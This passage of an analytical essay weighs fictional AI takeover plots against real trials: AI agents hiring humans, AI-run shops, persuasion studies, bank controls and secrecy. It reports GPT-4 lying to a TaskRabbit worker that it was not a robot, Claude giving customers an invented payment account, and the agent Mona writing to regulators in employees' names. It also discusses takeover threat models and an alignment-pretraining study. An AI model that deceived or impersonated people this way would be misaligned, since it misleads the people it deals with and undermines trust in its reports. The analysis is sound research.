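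*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden 2023) begins the history with Alan Turing. When Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, he referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants had destroyed their machines for fear of this. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how an intelligent machine might design a still better one, and remarked that it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

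Yudkowsky had replied to the charge before most of the scenarios existed. In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complained that people immediately mentioned *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* when he brought up advanced AI. He considered this a mistake even if they knew the films were fiction. He wrote that "stories don't use probability distributions" and argued that a novelist has to choose one outcome and make it exciting, while a forecaster should spread belief over many. A vivid film also becomes a starting point for people's estimates, and those who try to correct for it usually adjust too little.

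Yudkowsky made a related point in the 2008 chapter, where he wrote that storytellers announce what AIs will do, whereas someone trying to build a safe AI needs to know which starting conditions lead to which results. He and Walton both distrust accounts that treat AI as a human rebel in a machine's body.

Awkwardly, Yudkowsky, Tegmark and the *AI 2027* team all went on to tell stories. Yudkowsky defended fiction in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* by saying that nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience. He and Soares also tell readers that Sable's path is only an example, but that they are confident about the outcome. Readers may still remember the path, for the reasons he gave in 2007. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, liked much of their book but thought the Sable chapters sounded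 like needlessly dramatic science fiction.

Like the Daemon's plans, a takeover scenario becomes less likely with each step it needs. If it needs six steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole scenario has a 26 per cent chance. Defenders reply that the AI needs only one path to work. With ten independent paths, each with a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. But the paths are not independent, because they all assume a very capable AI that wants control and would all fail without one.

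The suspicion of borrowing seems most useful when applied to motive. Karnofsky openly set motive aside and asked only whether AIs could win if they tried. Yudkowsky calls the jump from ability to intention the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, after a superintelligence that could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, though nobody has shown that it would want to. Ryan gave P-1 hunger and fear, and Gibson gave Wintermute a compulsion to merge. Readers who know such stories may supply a motive without noticing that the argument lacks one. Scenario authors do argue for a motive elsewhere, mainly on the ground that money and survival help with almost any goal, and critics need to answer that argument.

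A story's origin can't settle whether it is plausible. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel about atomic bombs. The following year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which made real atomic bombs possible. Wells was right that atoms could release enormous energy but wrong that the bombs would go on exploding for weeks. Telling the correct idea from the mistaken one required physics. Similarly, whether an AI could hire someone depends on banks, employers and the AI, regardless of who thought of it first.

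Origin does affect how much weight the scenarios' agreement deserves. Bostrom reprinted Yudkowsky, Karnofsky cited Bostrom, and Yudkowsky co-wrote the 2025 book, so these scenarios agree partly because their writers read one another. Five scenarios that agree for this reason deserve less weight than five separate investigations that reached the same conclusion. Walton's concern about attention also still applies, because a real danger can distract people from another.

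### Stories as training data

AI developers train their models on text that includes science fiction and arguments about takeover, so a model might learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They gave the models thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time on the main set of questions. Removing most discussion of AI from the text, including villains such as HAL 9000, lowered the figure to 31 per cent. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AIs to the ordinary text, as about one per cent of the total, raised the figure only from 45 to 51 per cent. Adding the same quantity of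 documents about well-behaved AIs instead lowered it from 45 to 9 per cent.

The harmful effect was less consistent than the helpful one. The extra bad examples made no difference on a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents. After the further training that turns a model into an assistant, the model trained on the bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The synthetic documents also mixed science fiction and film plots with news articles and research papers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of novels. Takeover scenarios are also part of the text that models learn from, and Claude Opus 4.5 based a test question on the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 plans its successor. The models being tested had to choose whether the next AI would be loyal to its developers or to the models themselves.

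## Which of the novels' assumptions have been tested

The novels and the scenarios both assume that people will do jobs for a machine, that software can earn and keep money, that a program can persuade strangers, and that helpers will stay loyal and quiet. Language models have learned English from text, which answers Byrd's main objection to P-1. Since 2023, researchers, companies and journalists have also tried out parts of the recruiting plot.

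### Working for a machine

The most famous test, now mainly of historical interest, took place before OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, check whether the model could gain resources and copy itself. In one trial, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half-joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not and that it had trouble seeing images, and the worker solved the puzzle.

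GPT-4 could not use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its instructions. A researcher also suggested TaskRabbit. Retellings of this story often leave out this help. The model did invent the excuse. Overall, the testers found GPT-4 ineffective at gaining resources or copying itself.

Like the flight controller in Ryan's novel, the worker unknowingly helped an AI. Nobody knows whether the worker would have stopped after an honest answer, so it is unclear whether pay or deception secured the help. The trial involved one person and one small task, whereas Gregory gives up his job for P-1.

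Since February 2026, the website RentAHuman has let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, hire people directly. In December 2026 it advertised more than 787,000 profiles. A profile shows only that somebody has signed up, and there seem to be far fewer jobs than workers.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined the listings on RentAHuman and a much smaller rival on 31 May 2026. Of 981 listings, 779 were for an actual task, and about half of those required physical action. The sites labelled 676 of the 779 as coming from humans and 72 as coming from agents or bots, and those 72 were posted under only 20 displayed names. More than half of the 779 were already marked "cancelled".

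*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found that 99 of 303 RentAHuman listings, or 33 per cent, had arrived through channels meant for programs. YeckehZaare's labels put software's share at 9 per cent. The two figures measure different things, and neither shows whether a person or an agent thought of the job, since a person can decide what he wants and have an agent post the listing.

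Some people have done the work and been paid for it. In *Hire a human*, Pérez Colomé (2026) described someone who was paid $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours that October with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job". A Hungarian artist had placed the order to try out the site. In Porto, somebody earned €9 by walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The advertisement gave no reason for the task, and it is not clear whether a person or a program wrote it.

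The Porto job supports one of the odder assumptions in *Daemon*, that people will carry out instructions whose purpose they don't know. But the worker could see that the job was harmless, while a recruit in the novel who fits swords to a motorcycle has much more reason to ask questions.

Much of the rest is publicity. RentAHuman's founder told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans who run or use agents. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. heise online's *Rent a human* suggested that some of the nonsensical requests were posted to feed the hype about AI agents.

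Businesses managed by an AI provide better evidence, because their staff work there for months. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, opened a shop, Andon Market, in April 2026 and put an AI agent named Luna in charge. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by telephone and hired two full-time workers. One of them, Felix Johnson, was wary at first because of AI scams, according to Moneywise. AI Directory reports that Luna did not tell applicants it was an AI.

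Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, managed by another agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. The Star's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity, internet, food permits, and wholesale accounts. Mona also advertised for baristas.

Luna and Mona found their first helpers far more easily than any machine in the novels did. An advertisement draws strangers to the employer, as the Mailman's teleprinter did in *True Names*, but it reaches a whole city and nobody finds it suspicious. Gibson and Ryan wrote before employers hired people they had met only through a screen.

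Both agents, however, had a real company behind them. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. In August, humans reviewed and carried out Luna's first dismissal, of a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had written an attendance policy but forgot it until Andon Labs told it to search its records.

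Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. The wages are real, but a clerk who joins a startup's experiment with legal protection has not shown that he would work for a program that nobody was responsible for.

### Earning money

According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), Andon Labs has spent about two years studying when an AI could gain resources by itself. It began with a simulated vending machine that a model had to run for a year. One early model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to contact the FBI after concluding that someone had hacked its bank account. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to do better than the human Andon Labs used for comparison.

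The first real shop was a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In Project Vend, a trial in March and April 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop started with about $1,000 and had less than $800 a month later. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to nearly everyone. For a while it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

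By late 2025 the leading models could run a vending machine at a profit. But that December, reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* talked one into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The novels describe machines that manipulate people, but they seldom allow for the people who will try to manipulate a machine that deals with the public.

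Andon Market and the café are harder to run than a vending machine because they have rent and wages to pay. Luna received $100,000 and had $60,000 left by September 2026, which would last another seven or eight months at the same rate of spending. Its sales were far below the cost of running the AI itself.

The Stockholm café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,660) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. PBS put its sales by May at a little over $5,700, so customers had apparently come mostly out of curiosity. Tuutti (2026) reported in November, in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. Nine customers spending $10 each would bring in $90, which would probably not pay one barista for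 the day.

These trials support the idea that software can sell things and sometimes make a profit. They are evidence against the plot in which a machine gets rich soon after it gets online. P-1 has one advantage over Luna because it steals its computing time, but its plans require buildings and equipment that cost far more than a vending machine earns.

### Keeping it

None of the AIs in these trials owned money. Andon Labs' founders signed the shop's lease, and the company's staff approve large purchases. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so when it hires someone, the contract has to belong to its developer, the account's owner or the website. Incorporation only partly solved the same problem for Stiegler and Delaney's Valentina.

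P-1 avoids contracts by changing the banks' records, but an old accounting routine called reconciliation is designed to detect such changes. Suppose P-1 adds $500,000 to the account that pays Gregory's grant. The bank now owes its customers $500,000 more, but its cash, loans and other assets haven't changed. Staff or programs regularly compare the two sides of the accounts, which no longer balance. If P-1 also raises the bank's recorded balance at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, that figure won't match the Federal Reserve's own statement.

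The mismatch becomes a loss when Gregory's company pays a supplier at another bank, because the first bank then has to hand over real money. P-1 could instead take the $500,000 from other customers and keep the totals correct, but those customers could see the withdrawals on their statements. Banks worked this way in 1976, often with paper records that no program could alter. Sheldon was therefore right to doubt that administrators would be as careless as those in the novel.

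A real theft shows that such controls can partly fail. In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 orders to move almost $1 billion out of its account in New York. The banks involved stopped most of the transfers, including one for $20 million in which somebody noticed a spelling mistake, but the thieves still got away with $81 million. However, the central bank discovered the loss within days, while P-1 has to support a research company for months.

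Identity checks would make Gregory more important to P-1 than Ryan suggests, and much easier for Burke to find. American banks have had to verify the identity of new customers since 2003. Since 2018 they have also had to ask many companies to name anyone who owns a quarter or more of the business and one person who controls it. P-1's company could pass these checks because Gregory is a real man with a real address.

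The Daemon starts with legitimate money, and Sobol could pass any identity check while he was alive. But once a bank learns of his death, it normally freezes his accounts until his executors take over, and the lenders he cheated can go to court to recover what he sent abroad. Money he has already moved must belong to living people or to companies with living directors. Any of them could keep it, and Sobol could no longer sue to get it back.

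The protection money is more realistic. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims of ransomware, which locks up an organisation's data until it pays, paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. The Daemon would collect a similar amount, $1 billion a year, by taking one per cent of revenue from a thousand companies. But the ransoms went to human gangs, and victims usually paid once rather than every year.

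Sobol wants a share every year, and each company's accountants would have to record it as payment for something. Suppose each auditor has only a one per cent chance per year of questioning the entry. With a thousand companies, the chance that every auditor lets it pass in a given year is about one in 23,000. Some managers would lie to protect their data, but Suarez's plot requires nearly all of them to lie well.

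Bitcoin began in 2009, too late for these novels to use it. Whoever knows the private key controls the coins, so a program can hold them without a bank. The program would still need ordinary money to pay most rents and wages, and the exchanges that convert bitcoin into ordinary money generally have to identify their customers, as banks do.

### Persuading strangers

Large trials have tested persuasion much more thoroughly than employment. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published the biggest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, in *Science* in December 2025. Almost 77,000 British adults took part in three experiments with 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the experiment, and the researchers compared them with people no model had tried to persuade.

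The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. More than a third of the effect remained a month later. The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with facts and figures, though about 30 per cent of the claims in the most persuasive set-up were inaccurate. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than one point.

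That last result seems to be only weak evidence against the profiling in *Neuromancer*. Wintermute studies every recruit, but mostly to decide whom to approach and what to offer, such as the repair of Case's nerves. Hackenburg's models could not choose their audience and could offer only arguments.

People were harder to persuade when they already had strong loyalties. In a trial that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* the same month, about 2,300 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential election with a language model. A model arguing for Kamala Harris shifted likely Trump voters by about four points on a 100-point scale. In similar trials in Canada and Poland, the shift was around ten points.

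Changing a person's opinion is very different from getting him to obey. Nobody checks afterwards whether a study participant acts on his new view, and he risks nothing by agreeing, whereas someone who signs a lease for a machine risks money and perhaps prison. He can take time to decide, ask his wife or call the police, and the machine will probably have to persuade him again for the next task. Study participants have also agreed to have the conversation, usually for a fee, while a stranger who receives an odd message can delete it.

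Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came a little closer to measuring action in May 2025. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, about 1,200 people took a quiz for money while a partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer their answers. Claude was more successful than the human partners, who could earn a bonus for persuading people. When Claude argued for wrong answers, participants scored about 15 points lower than people who had no partner. They lost a little money by following its advice, though they thought they were choosing the right answer.

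In his classic experiments on obedience in the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had a human experimenter tell volunteers to give what they believed were electric shocks to a man in another room. When the experimenter sat nearby, 26 of 40 went on to the highest level. When he gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth did, and some falsely told him they were raising the voltage. The lower figure is more relevant to a networked AI, which always gives its orders from a distance. Even so, a machine that asked enough people might find some who would do terrible things.

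The trials therefore support the novels' scenes of persuasion better than the commitments people make afterward. P-1 could plausibly win an argument with Hundley, but Hundley's move to a new company depends more on the chance to build his invention, and trials of political opinions don't measure the effect of such an offer.

### Loyalty and silence

Helpers who don't know whom they serve can be useful for one task, but their ignorance only partly protects the employer. In February 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died. They said men they knew had paid them to play pranks for a video show. Police arrested both women within days, and the women described the men who had hired them, but by then four North Korean suspects had left the country.

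This supports the novelists' belief that pay and a false story can get people to do something they would otherwise refuse. It also shows how quickly control over them fails. The women had no loyalty to their employers and strong reasons to talk. They could describe faces, whereas someone recruited by a networked AI might have only a telephone number and a payment to show the police. Even those records could help investigators, who make considerable progress with less in *Neuromancer*.

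Some helpers don't know they are part of a scheme. In March 2024 an Uber driver in Ohio, Lo-Letha Hall, went to collect a package from William Brock, an 81-year-old man whom criminals had been threatening by telephone. The criminals had ordered the ride, and Hall knew nothing about their scheme. Brock thought she was one of them and shot her dead. An ordinary delivery service can thus act as a go-between without anyone there agreeing to it, and the courier bears the danger.

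Small online jobs can serve bad purposes too. *Bad Job*, a 2021 US Federal Trade Commission study by Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino, looked at abusive work on smaller websites that pay people for brief tasks. Such workers may never see what their task contributes to, so they have little to keep secret. That suits a plan made of many small pieces, like the one in *Daemon*, better than it suits Wintermute's burglary.

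People who do know a secret can keep it for a surprisingly long time. In the 2016 paper *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist David Robert Grimes used three exposed secrets, including the American surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed, to estimate how often insiders talk. His lowest estimate was about four leaks per million people per year. At that rate, 5,000 operatives would have a six per cent chance of exposing the Daemon within three years.

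That is probably far too generous to Sobol. Grimes chose the figure to favour secrecy, and his model rests on only three cases, all eventually exposed. The people who kept the secret Snowden exposed had passed background checks and faced prison if they spoke, whereas the Daemon recruits identity thieves and resentful employees.

There is little evidence about loyalty to an AI employer, and it does not reflect very well on the employer. A clerk at Andon Market told *IEEE Spectrum* that he sometimes ignores Luna's instructions because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps asking him to remove a loose coaster that is really an electrical cover. In Stockholm, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that the baristas put such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

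Mona has given its staff more serious reasons to complain. It often messages them outside working hours, and it wrote to city regulators in the names of two employees. Andon Labs has itself published Mona's mistakes, so the baristas are not betraying anyone by displaying them. A secret employer would need its staff to tolerate such mistakes and tell nobody.

People may be more loyal to an AI they consider a friend than to one that pays them. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many ChatGPT users had grown fond of, with GPT-5. Some wrote that they had lost a friend, and users protested and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. Like Mannie with Mike, these users defended something they knew was a program, though they gave up very little to do so and acted without any request from GPT-4o. Luna has inspired no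 similar loyalty. The clerk called it a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when staff need time off.
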